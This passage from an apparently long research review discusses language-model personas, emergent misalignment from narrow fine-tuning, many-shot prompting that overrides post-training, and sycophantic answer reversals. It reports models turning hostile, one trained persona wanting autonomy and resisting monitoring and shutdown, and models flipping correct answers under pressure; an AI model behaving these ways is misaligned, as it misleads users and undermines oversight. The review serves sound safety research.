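Here h is the activation, v is a vector of length 1 along the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position and τ is the minimum position. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2 units in the direction of the Assistant. If the position is 8, it changes nothing. Capping activations in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that requested a harmful persona, without lowering performance on four tests of ability. In replays of the worrying conversations, the capped models hedged or encouraged the user to seek support from other people.

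These results show that a model's position on the axis affects how it behaves, but they give little evidence that the position persists. A formula based only on the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but the same kind of formula explained only 10 per cent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. The position therefore seems to depend mainly on what the user has just written. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the simulated users reacted to the model, so their messages partly reflected earlier turns. Lu and colleagues also didn't test frontier models or models in reasoning mode.

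### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, can change a model's behaviour well beyond the subject of the examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of code with security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers, such as praise for dictators, to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rate of such answers as 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a broader set of 48. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means at odds with human interests. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

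The persona hypothesis explains this contrast well. Someone who puts flaws in code without being asked is probably careless or malicious, but someone who does so for a class is probably a teacher. Researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, one of the original researchers describes a version that used only sequences of numbers, including numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The model gave misaligned answers when the test questions were formatted similarly to the training data.

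A prompt can have a similar effect without any change to the weights. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 1 to 24 per cent of the time when the prompt contained 16 narrow examples, and sometimes when it contained only 2. Larger models were typically more susceptible. The paper attributes the effect to a conflict between safety and following the context. As evidence, it reports that instructions to put safety first reduced the effect and instructions to follow the context increased it.

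Examples that are individually harmless can also change a model's persona. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B questions and answers containing true facts about Adolf Hitler's life, such as that the speaker was born in Austria near the German border. After 5 to 10 such facts, the model began to identify as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. This is close to what the hypothesis predicts, since the facts share little except the person they describe.

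Nadaf looked for the mechanism in Qwen2.5 14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same replies twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations defined a small set of directions for each of four subjects, and these sets overlapped far more than random directions would. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while removing these directions from its activations. This reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, whereas removing random directions made almost no difference. Adding the directions to the original model at increasing strengths raised the rate from zero to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 per cent.

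This is good evidence that narrow training can draw on something the model already had. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it may have blocked all bad behaviour. The model's answers also lacked the contrast between flawed code and teaching material. Training on ordinary flawed code produced misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and training on the teaching version 4.5 to 8.0 per cent.

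Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three kinds of explanation: a hidden persona that training strengthens, the intent that the data imply, and properties of the training process. It also notes that measured rates shift substantially when researchers use a different judge to score the same answers or change the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned.

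### The argument for a few stable personas

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) suggests that some personas may be stable states. The paper asks which parts of an AI system, if any, we should count as minds, and looks for characters distinct enough to qualify. It argues that certain personality directions give models access to a wide range of behaviour, that these directions form a low-dimensional space, and that models tend to settle into separate regions of it. A region is a "basin of attraction" to the extent that models readily enter it and resist leaving it.

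Beckmann and Butlin propose three candidates. They are most confident about the helpful assistant, which post-training deliberately reinforces and which models leave only under conversational pressure. The second is an "evil" persona. Models trained on different kinds of harmful advice developed similar internal directions, and Beckmann and Butlin cite Ududec and colleagues (2026), who found that a model that had become "evil" during a conversation was difficult to steer back.

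They call the third candidate Aura, the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the apparently conscious entity that some users believe they have discovered in a chatbot. Qwen moved toward this behaviour in the conversations about AI consciousness. In a separate study that Beckmann and Butlin describe, training on 600 short exchanges in which a model claimed to be conscious also produced a desire for autonomy and negative attitudes toward monitoring and shutdown.

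Other evidence suggests that models can easily enter the "evil" region. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a model could learn to give bad advice on one subject without becoming broadly misaligned, but only if they added a training penalty to prevent the wider change. The broadly misaligned solution fitted the training data better and was more robust to disturbance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training schedule to look for an alternative. They found no strong runs that learned the task equally well and were better aligned on other questions.

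According to Beckmann and Butlin, most roles are much shallower than these personas, and a model can play Charles Darwin convincingly without having a Darwin region. Their main evidence comes from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), in which Sturgeon, Africa and Black trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical characters and used probes to measure how strongly it represented the characters' outdated beliefs as true. On a scale where typical false statements score 0 and typical true ones score 1, ordinary training on a role raised the scores of these beliefs by only 0.05. Emergent misalignment raised the scores of false claims about historical atrocities and their perpetrators by 0.28.

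Sturgeon and colleagues also presented the model with false claims as if it had made them, then challenged those claims. After ordinary role training, the model defended the claims 14 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the misaligned model. A more intensive method of character training raised the probe score by 0.12, between the increases for the other two, and the model defended its character's beliefs 62 per cent of the time. The claims differed between the two kinds of experiment, so the comparison is rough. Still, these results look more like a range of depths than a division into shallow roles and deep personas.

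### Evidence that personas vary continuously

A rival view is that narrow training generalizes as usual, with the strongest effects on prompts that resemble the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues tested this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), using models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5 27B. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each model's activations for 822 test prompts were from its activations for the training data. After fine-tuning, the models gave less harmful answers to the more distant prompts. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and data. They calculated the correlations from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the link would be weaker for single prompts.

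Li and colleagues also question whether there is one "evil" region. Training on medical and on financial advice gave similar internal directions, but the direction from flawed code was almost unrelated to the medical one. Removing the flawed-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice increased its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent. Changing the format of the training data but not its content cut the effect by about half on average. If the effect depended only on the implied character, format should not matter so much.

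When they instead instructed models to be evil, they found no consistent link with distance. The correlation averaged close to zero but ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across models, so the contrast with fine-tuning is less clear than the averages suggest. A defender of the persona view could also reply that fine-tuning makes a harmful character available, and that the model is more likely to play it when the prompt resembles the training data. This would fit *Conditional misalignment*, in which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that several remedies make a model look safe on standard tests, but that the model still misbehaves in contexts like those it was trained on.

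The effects also vary smoothly with the amount of learning. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe or excessively flattering answers on one subject, then measured how often they did so on others. They compared the two rates using

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

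where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. With invented values of −0.5 for α and 0.6 for β, rates of 16, 50 and 84 per cent on the training subject would predict rates of 14, 31 and 54 per cent on the new one. For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted all five models. It was less reliable for predicting a model that they had left out of the fit, especially for unsafe answers.

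Mukherjee and colleagues found no sudden jump from narrow to broad misconduct, which seems to favour the continuous view, although a smooth average can also hide two distinct states. A model that plays a harmful character in 30 per cent of conversations and the Assistant in the rest can give harmful answers at the same overall rate as a model with one intermediate character. An experimenter could tell them apart by asking several questions in each conversation and checking whether the harmful answers are concentrated in certain conversations.

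Prompted personas are no more uniform than trained ones. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 attributes that a prompt can give a speaker, such as risk tolerance. They measured how post-training had changed each attribute's effect on answers, and tested whether the pattern in one model helped predict the pattern in another. In 40 of 42 cases, the other model's pattern predicted less accurately than a single multiplier applied to every attribute. They also had to refit the patterns after rewording the prompts. These are single attributes, so the results don't rule out stable characters, but a persona measured with one set of prompts may look different with another.

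### Personas and the four tests

The evidence is strongest for the first test, whether linked beliefs change together. Fine-tuning a model on one subject changes its behavior on many others, and facts about a person's life can change its answers to unrelated questions. People who hold the rival view accept this too, and disagree mainly about why the changes spread.

There is also evidence that small changes to an input can have disproportionately large effects. In models with emergent misalignment, Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of a question, leaving its meaning largely unchanged. Depending on the model, average harm scores varied across the different endings by 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale. This sensitivity could arise near the boundary between two stable personas, but a model with a single steep threshold would also show it.

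The evidence that the same conditions can produce two distinct outcomes is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues looked for an alternative result of training and did not find a good one, while Soligo and colleagues obtained an alternative by changing the training conditions. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) found that models talking to themselves settle into recurring end states, but it distinguished the end states of different models, and the hypothesis requires two distinct end states in the same model.

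In July 2025, the Grok chatbot's account on X began to praise Hitler and grew worse over 16 hours, while the version on the website of its developer, xAI, did not. Understanding AI suggests that the account was reading users' reactions to its own posts, which would create a feedback loop that could reinforce the behavior. Comparing the two versions can't isolate the effect of that loop because, according to xAI, someone had also added new instructions to the account's context.

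The removal test is hard to apply to fine-tuning. Beckmann and Butlin point out that fine-tuning can have the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the activations every time the model runs, which corresponds to a constant h in the equation m = tanh(k·m + h). A fine-tuned model may keep its new persona in every conversation only because h is never removed.

Conversations are a fairer test, and their results are mixed. In one example, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play a broker who dealt in inside information. The model complied with several unethical requests. After a series of ordinary practical questions, with the original instruction still in the context, it returned to the Assistant's range and refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. This suggests that the model tends to return to the Assistant state, but it is evidence against the broker persona being stable.

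Beckmann and Butlin tested Aura more directly in what they describe as a preliminary experiment. As a model reads a conversation, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them to process later tokens. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had adopted the Aura persona and, without changing the text, shifted these stored results toward the Assistant, but only for the model's own replies. Asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited one always called itself a language model. Over twelve further questions, the edit lowered the average score for Aura-like answers from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9.

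So the model's earlier replies help sustain the persona, as a feedback loop requires. The experiment does not show whether those replies could sustain it without the user's encouragement. Testing that would require deleting the user's messages about consciousness while keeping the model's replies.

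## How evidence in the prompt adds up to a sudden change

A handful of harmless facts led Llama 3.3 70B to identify as Hitler, although no single fact made it obvious whom they described. To judge whether such a change is a switch between two stable states, we need to know how pieces of evidence in a prompt combine.

Researchers have studied this mostly with many-shot prompting, where a prompt contains dozens or hundreds of examples of a behaviour before the question of interest. Enough examples can lead a model to behave in ways its post-training discouraged. As the number of examples grows, the behaviour typically changes slowly at first, then quickly, and finally levels off.

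*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) explains this S-shaped curve with a formula that also predicts where the favoured answer will change.

### From Bayes' rule to a threshold

Suppose a model is weighing two hypotheses: that the speaker in the text has a certain persona, and that the speaker does not. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the new odds by multiplying the old odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

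new log-odds = prior log-odds + log of the likelihood ratio

The prior log-odds b describe the model's belief before it reads any examples. They are negative for a persona the model would not normally adopt.

The second term depends on the number of examples, N, all of which show the persona's answer to some question. An ideal reasoner who treated the examples as independent would count each one equally, so the evidence would grow in proportion to N. Language models seem to discount later examples. Earlier studies had found that the part of a model's surprise that examples can remove falls roughly as A/n^α by the nth example, where A is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1. Adding up these amounts from the first example to the Nth gives approximately

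A/(1 − α) · N^(1−α) = γN^(1−α)

where γ stands for A/(1 − α). If α is 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of N, so it takes four times as many examples to provide twice as much evidence. Bayes' rule does not require this discount. Bigelow and colleagues included it because it matches how models had behaved in earlier experiments.

Steering adds a third term. The researchers took a model's average activations when it gave the persona's answers, subtracted its average activations when it gave the opposite answers, and added a multiple m of the resulting vector while the model ran. If the log-odds depend linearly on how far the activations lie in this direction, steering changes them by a fixed amount, a·m, whatever the prompt contains. It therefore acts like a change in the prior. The complete formula is

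log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, unlike in the earlier equation m = tanh(k·m + h), where it was the average stance of a group of beliefs.

The favoured answer changes when the log-odds reach zero. Solving for N gives the threshold:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

This applies as long as a·m + b is negative. Otherwise the model already favours the persona's answer, or is undecided, without any examples.

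### The seventeenth example

For example, let b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the log-odds are −4 + √N. The last column includes steering that adds 1 to the log-odds.

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 4 | −2.00 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 8 | −1.17 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| 9 | −1.00 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
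| 17 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 1.66 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 64 | 4.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Without steering, the threshold is 4² = 16 examples. The seventeenth example changes the favoured answer, although it adds only about three percentage points. No example adds more than about 3.4 points. The seventeenth also adds less evidence than any example before it, raising the log-odds by 0.12, compared with 1 for the first.

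Steering worth +1 lowers the threshold from 16 examples to 3² = 9. The threshold grows with the square of the model's initial doubt, so doubling b to −8 would raise it from 16 to 64. Near the threshold, a small change in either the number of examples or the steering can change the answer. With 12 examples, for instance, the same steering raises the probability from 0.37 to 0.61.

The probability can rise much more steeply when each example carries more evidence. If b is −8 and γ is 4, the threshold is 4 examples. The probability rises from 0.26 at three examples to 0.50 at four and 0.72 at five, so a single example changes the probability itself substantially.

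### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist, and someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each persona had a dataset of 1,000 statements, and the model answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether it would say each one. The persona's answer was "yes" for only half of the statements, so a model could not match the persona just by agreeing with everything.

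Before each test question, the prompt contained 0 to 128 example exchanges in which the assistant answered in character. The researchers calculated the probability of the persona's answer from the model's scores for "Yes" and "No", and averaged it over 100 random selections of examples. They did this for 25 different example counts and 29 steering strengths. For each persona, they estimated a, b, γ and α from the results at most of the steering strengths and used these estimates to predict the results at the rest.

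For Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98, and the predicted and measured thresholds had a correlation of 0.97. The corresponding correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen2.5 7B, and both were 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. The formula also fitted Llama 3.1 70B, with a correlation of 0.98 for the probabilities, but that model began matching a persona after only a few examples.

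The formula also applies beyond personas. In another task, Llama 3.1 8B learned from examples in the prompt to use the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" with their meanings switched. This took far more examples, but the correlation was still 0.96. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the model readily adopted from the start, such as an interest in science.

These fits are impressive for a formula with four adjustable numbers, but it was tested only on new steering strengths. It had already been fitted to the same persona and the same numbers of examples, so the results do not show that it could predict the threshold for a new persona. The predicted thresholds are a harder test than the predicted probabilities, because many of the measured probabilities lay on a long plateau near 1, where almost any S-shaped curve would be accurate.

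Steering had the expected effect only within a limited range. When the researchers made it much stronger, the answers approached an equal split between yes and no, even after many examples. In Phi-4-mini, a smaller model, steering had no clear effect.

### Belief or imitation

A smooth S-shaped curve might come from copying rather than from a belief about the speaker. Language models contain attention components called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. With enough examples, this copying alone could change the model's answer.

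*Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) used the same threshold formula to investigate this in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers arranged 16 unrelated words in a four-by-four grid or a ring, and wrote long sequences by moving at random from one word to a neighbouring one. The model had to continue each sequence with a neighbour of its last word. Some prompts mixed stretches from a grid and a ring, so that the two structures competed.

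The model behaved as if it had started with a lower prior probability for the grid, which takes 96 bits to describe, than for the ring, which takes 64. Kowalyshyn and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was inferring structure, because copying by an induction head should not depend on how simple the network is. But the grid also has 24 connections, compared with the ring's 16, so a sequence of a given length shows each connection less often, which could slow down copying too.

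Their other evidence is more persuasive. When a prompt contained equal amounts of the two structures, the model's activations represented both at once, along separate directions. The researchers also inserted activations from a prompt about one structure into a prompt about the other. This made the model favour valid neighbours in the first structure, even for pairs of words that had never appeared side by side in the second prompt. But the effect on these unseen pairs emerged only in later layers, so copying probably still mattered. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the two processes work in parallel.

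Models do not handle every kind of evidence as Bayes' rule requires. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5-turbo science questions and asked how confident it was in its answers. As expected, its average confidence was higher with a relevant passage (94 per cent) than with no passage (85 per cent). But a passage from a different question lowered it to 71 per cent, although irrelevant evidence should have made no difference. The formula is therefore better treated as an accurate description of how consistent examples add up than as proof that models reason by Bayes' rule in general.

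### Why a threshold is not enough for multistability

For any number of examples and any steering strength, the formula gives exactly one value for the log-odds. We can compare this directly with the earlier equation by putting the probability p on the same scale from −1 to +1. The stance is then 2p − 1, and a little algebra shows that

2p − 1 = tanh(log-odds / 2)

This is the equation m = tanh(k·m + h) with k = 0 and h equal to half the log-odds. The stance does not influence itself, so the evidence alone determines it, and there is never a second stable state, however steep the curve becomes.

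The formula therefore fails the removal test. In the example with a threshold of 16, deleting 8 of 17 examples returns the probability to 0.27, the same value it had after the model read the first 9 examples.

Contrary evidence would also work quickly. In the formula's derivation, each example of the opposite behaviour cancels one example of the persona's, and the discount depends on the total number of examples. After 17 examples for the persona and one against, the evidence is (17 − 1)/√18 = 3.77, which is less than the 4 needed to overcome the initial doubt. One contrary example would therefore restore the old answer, whereas the group of beliefs with k = 1.5 needed ten opposing pushes after it had flipped. Bigelow and colleagues did not test this prediction, because they used only examples that agreed with one another. The section "Whether a changed belief lasts" covers how resistant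 such a belief is to new evidence.

The experiment gave multiple stable states little chance to appear, so the close fit does not show that language models lack them. The researchers wrote all of the assistant's earlier replies and measured one probability at the end of each prompt. The prompts never included the model's own replies, so its stance at one point could not affect its stance later.

Averaging may also have concealed abrupt changes. Suppose each of 100 selections of examples flipped the model completely at its own point, 24 of them by the eighth example, 50 by the sixteenth and 84 by the thirty-second. Averaging the results would give the same probabilities as in the worked example. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their formula fits averages better than it fits the raw data.

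### Whether the order of the evidence matters

The formula ignores the order of the examples, but in a system with two stable states, order can change the outcome. If the group of beliefs with k = 1.5 receives five pushes of 0.05 toward acceptance and then five toward rejection, the first five put it in the upper state. The next five only return the total evidence to zero, so the group stays there and ends at +0.86. If the same pushes come in the reverse order, it ends at −0.86.

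Reordering a fixed set of evidence is therefore an informative experiment. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (October 2026), Igoe, Grand and colleagues did this with biological hypotheses, such as that a drug increases the activity of a particular gene in one type of cancer cell. The model read the results of related experiments and stated the probability that the hypothesis was true. The researchers placed one compelling result first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten, and filled the other places with the same neutral results in the same order.

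The researchers measured the effect in decibans, a logarithmic unit in which an increase of 10 multiplies the odds by ten. In four of the seven models, the result counted for more when it came first. The difference was largest, at 1.01 decibans, in a version of Qwen3 30B that the researchers had trained to output a probability directly. In the original Qwen3 30B, it was 0.69 decibans when the model answered without reasoning and 0.20 when it reasoned. In Claude Opus 5, the result counted for 0.27 decibans less when it came first, and GPT-5.6-sol showed no clear effect.

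These differences are small. A change of 1.01 decibans would raise a probability from 50 per cent to about 56 per cent, so it could reverse the favoured answer only when the model was already close to undecided. The multistable group ends at a probability of about 93 per cent or 7 per cent, depending on the order of the evidence. But the experiment moved only one piece of supporting evidence among neutral ones, so it could have missed a larger effect that appears only when a run of evidence for one side comes before a run for the other.

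Igoe and colleagues also gave models a supporting result together with an otherwise identical opposing one. If evidence simply adds up, the combined effect on the log-odds should equal the sum of the two separate effects. The combined effect differed from this sum by an average of 0.26 decibans for GPT-5.6-sol, 1.55 for Claude Opus 5, and 7.54 for Qwen3 30B without reasoning. At least for the strongest of these models, adding log-odds is a good approximation even when the evidence conflicts.

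Some models give more weight to what comes last. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave nine open models arithmetic problems along with a message that proposed an answer. For 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127, the message might report that a calculator gave 137. They measured the model's log-odds between competing answers before and after the message, and found that a simple rule described the change:

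new log-odds = w × old log-odds + effect of the message

A Bayesian reasoner would keep its earlier belief at full strength (w = 1). The measured values of w ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, so every model partly discarded its earlier belief. The models discarded more when the message appeared to be a tool's output than when it came from a user.

With w = 0.5, order alone can reverse an answer. Suppose an undecided model receives one message worth +2 and another worth −2. The final log-odds are 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −1 (a probability of 27 per cent) if the positive message comes first, and +1 (73 per cent) if the negative one does. When Kawada and Kellis presented two messages in both orders, the later one did count for more, and a second message that agreed with the first added less than the first had.

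This rule has only one stable state, though an experimenter who saw only the 27 and the 73 might conclude that the model had two. If new messages worth +2 kept arriving, a model that started with log-odds of −10 would go to −3, 0.5 and 2.25, and eventually settle at 4. So would one that started at +10. As long as w is below 1, the starting point matters less with each message. An early lead could grow by itself only if w were above 1, and none of the nine models came close to that.

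Two other experiments are consistent with this account. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), a language model's final estimate changed with the order of the same observations, whereas a standard statistical model always reached the same estimate. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model read 1,000 random numbers centred on 300 and then a series centred on 700. The average of its predictions moved quickly to the new value, although its uncertainty took longer to settle.

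### What debate, persuasion and reading do

Most of these experiments used short, tidy pieces of evidence, but Geng and colleagues studied contexts closer to everyday use. They asked a model a question, gave it a task that filled its context with text, and then asked the question again.

The questions for debate and persuasion covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns. In a debate, two models took opposing sides and tried to convince each other. In persuasion, only one model tried to change the other's mind, over ten rounds. The other two tasks used 51 political questions on subjects such as gun control and single-use plastics. In one, the model read up to 80,000 words by or about a political figure, and in the other it did its own research on the web and took notes.

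The researchers measured stated beliefs by having the model choose between two opposing statements. They measured behaviour by giving it a practical task in which its choice of tool or action implied a position, as booking a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each measure changed, with stated beliefs first. The persuasion figures are for arguments that relied on relevant facts.

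| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
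| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

Of the six models, all from 2025, GPT-5 changed its stated beliefs most often in conversation, and Grok 4 most often after reading. After debates, GPT-5 changed its statements more often than its actions, while Claude Sonnet 4 did the reverse. Research affected stated beliefs less than reading did, perhaps because the research programs collected short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books.

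In *The malleable mind* (2026), an article for AIhub, Geng explains that models shifted toward the political leaning of the texts they read, whether conservative or progressive. The changes were therefore not just random variation. Geng adds that more capable models often shifted further, possibly because they make better use of a long context.

During persuasion, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed many of their stated beliefs in the first few rounds, but their behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. For reading, the researchers compared passages of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens, and longer conservative texts generally produced larger shifts. Progressive texts tended to change an answer early or not at all, but the models already leaned progressive on these questions, so their answers had less room to shift in that direction.

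Geng and colleagues also tested which sentences in a text changed the model's answers. Across three conservative works and ten political topics, reading the full text changed Grok 4's answer in 90 per cent of cases. The figure was still 90 per cent when they blanked out the 200 sentences most closely related to each topic. They conclude that the overall framing of a text matters more than specific information about the topic. Yet the ten most relevant sentences alone changed 77 per cent of the answers. For Grok 4, then, either the framing or a few direct statements could be enough to change an answer. One would expect this if many pieces of evidence point the same way and their total is well past the threshold for a change.

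### Telling drift from flips

The 54.7 per cent figure measures how often GPT-5 had switched sides by the end of a debate, but not how far or how suddenly its position moved.

Measuring the degree of agreement helps only a little, because an average shift doesn't distinguish drift from flips. After a debate, GPT-5's answers moved an average of 29.2 points away from its original position on a scale from 0 to 100. Every answer could have moved by about 29 points, which would suggest drift, or a third of them could have moved by about 88 while the rest stayed where they were, which would suggest flips.

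Publishing the full distribution of changes would separate these two cases, but it wouldn't show whether any change was sudden. An answer that moved 88 points over a ten-round debate might have moved about 9 points per round. To find out, an experimenter has to measure the belief after every round.

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tracked models' positions over five turns in 289 conversations. After each turn, a second model judged whether the model being tested agreed with a claim, disagreed, was neutral or refused to answer. The most common changes were from neutral to agreement (76 times) and from neutral to disagreement (63 times). When the user questioned the model directly, it typically resisted at first and then gave way over several turns. When the user argued for a position, the model often conceded in its first reply, which left little room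 for further change.

Four labels are too coarse to show how large a step from neutral to agreement was. Measuring log-odds after every turn would show this, and repeating the same script many times would show whether the runs form two clusters. If a model follows the threshold formula, all runs of a script that ends near the threshold should finish with probabilities close to 50 per cent instead of splitting into two clusters.

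## Answers that reverse after one challenge

A model can reverse its answer when a user objects with a few words such as "Are you sure?", even though such objections often contain no evidence. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives in to a user's view or pressure without a good reason.

In the basic experiment, the model answers a question, the user objects, and the model answers again. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested ten models this way on seven classification tasks. The models changed 46 per cent of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points. The rate of changed answers ranged from 10 per cent for PaLM 2 Bison to 69 per cent for Llama 2 7B. It also depended on the wording of the objection. Models changed 24 per cent of answers after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 57 per cent after "I don't think so,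 are you sure?"

All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones. GPT-4, for instance, changed 30 per cent of its wrong answers and 10 per cent of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell, because it had started with far more right answers than wrong ones.

Some of these changes might come from repeating the question rather than from the user's challenge. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemini 1.5 Flash in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*. When they repeated 500 maths questions nine times without comment, accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points. When they replied "You are wrong" nine times to questions from the same collection, accuracy fell from 41 per cent to a low of 29 per cent.

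They also found that a simple formula described how accuracy changed over many challenges. If the chance of each kind of change stays the same from turn to turn, accuracy eventually settles at

P(wrong → right) / [P(right → wrong) + P(wrong → right)]

If, for example, a wrong answer had a 0.05 chance of being corrected each time and a right answer had a 0.10 chance of becoming wrong, accuracy would settle at one third, whatever its starting value. Under this formula the first answer has no lasting influence, which would be evidence against two stable states. But He and colleagues tested the formula only on averages over many questions. A mixture of questions whose answers never change and others whose answers change constantly would produce the same curve.

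### Arguments for a wrong answer

In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested objections that come with a reason. They had models write arguments of one to ten sentences for wrong options in multiple-choice questions, then asked each question normally in a fresh conversation. If the model answered correctly, they presented the argument, said that it supported another choice, and asked again. They used 2,052 questions from 57 subjects and seven models with reasoning turned off.

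After one challenge, Qwen3.5 35B changed 17.5 per cent of its right answers, Gemma 4 26B 23.0 per cent, GPT-5.1 23.4 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 97.3 per cent. The length of the argument made little difference on average. One-sentence arguments changed 48.4 per cent of answers and ten-sentence arguments 50.2 per cent, although longer arguments worked noticeably better on two of the smaller Qwen models. Differences between the challenged models accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in flip rates, and differences between the models that wrote the arguments for only 12 per cent. Averaged over the models, the flip rate was 21 per cent in elementary mathematics, where a model can check the answer, and 81 per cent in moral disputes.

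The researchers then kept the argument the same but added a note saying that the model had written it in an earlier session. This attribution raised every model's flip rate, by 7.1 percentage points on average and by 18.7 for Qwen3.5 4B. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 23.4 to 30.4 per cent.

The experiment only challenged right answers with wrong arguments. A low flip rate could therefore mean that the model can distinguish good arguments from bad ones, or that it rarely changes its answer whatever the argument. Distinguishing the two would require testing good arguments against wrong answers.

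### Pressure that adapts to the model

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond when a user keeps arguing for a mistaken belief. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, who would not give up the belief. After each reply, the simulated user chose one of 24 tactics, such as an appeal to emotion or to what everybody knows, and wrote a new one-sentence challenge. A judge, also Claude Sonnet 5, scored how firmly the reply held the correct position, from 4 (most firmly) to 0. The conversation ended after 25 turns or when the score reached 0, meaning the model had asserted the mistaken belief as a general truth.

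The researchers used 100 questions that assumed something false and 100 requests for advice that assumed a stereotype. The table shows the percentage of conversations that had ended in collapse by turn 5 and by turn 25.

| Model | False claim, turn 5 | False claim, turn 25 | Stereotype, turn 5 | Stereotype, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
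| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

The figures for false claims include 2 to 8 conversations per model in which the first reply already failed to state the correct position.

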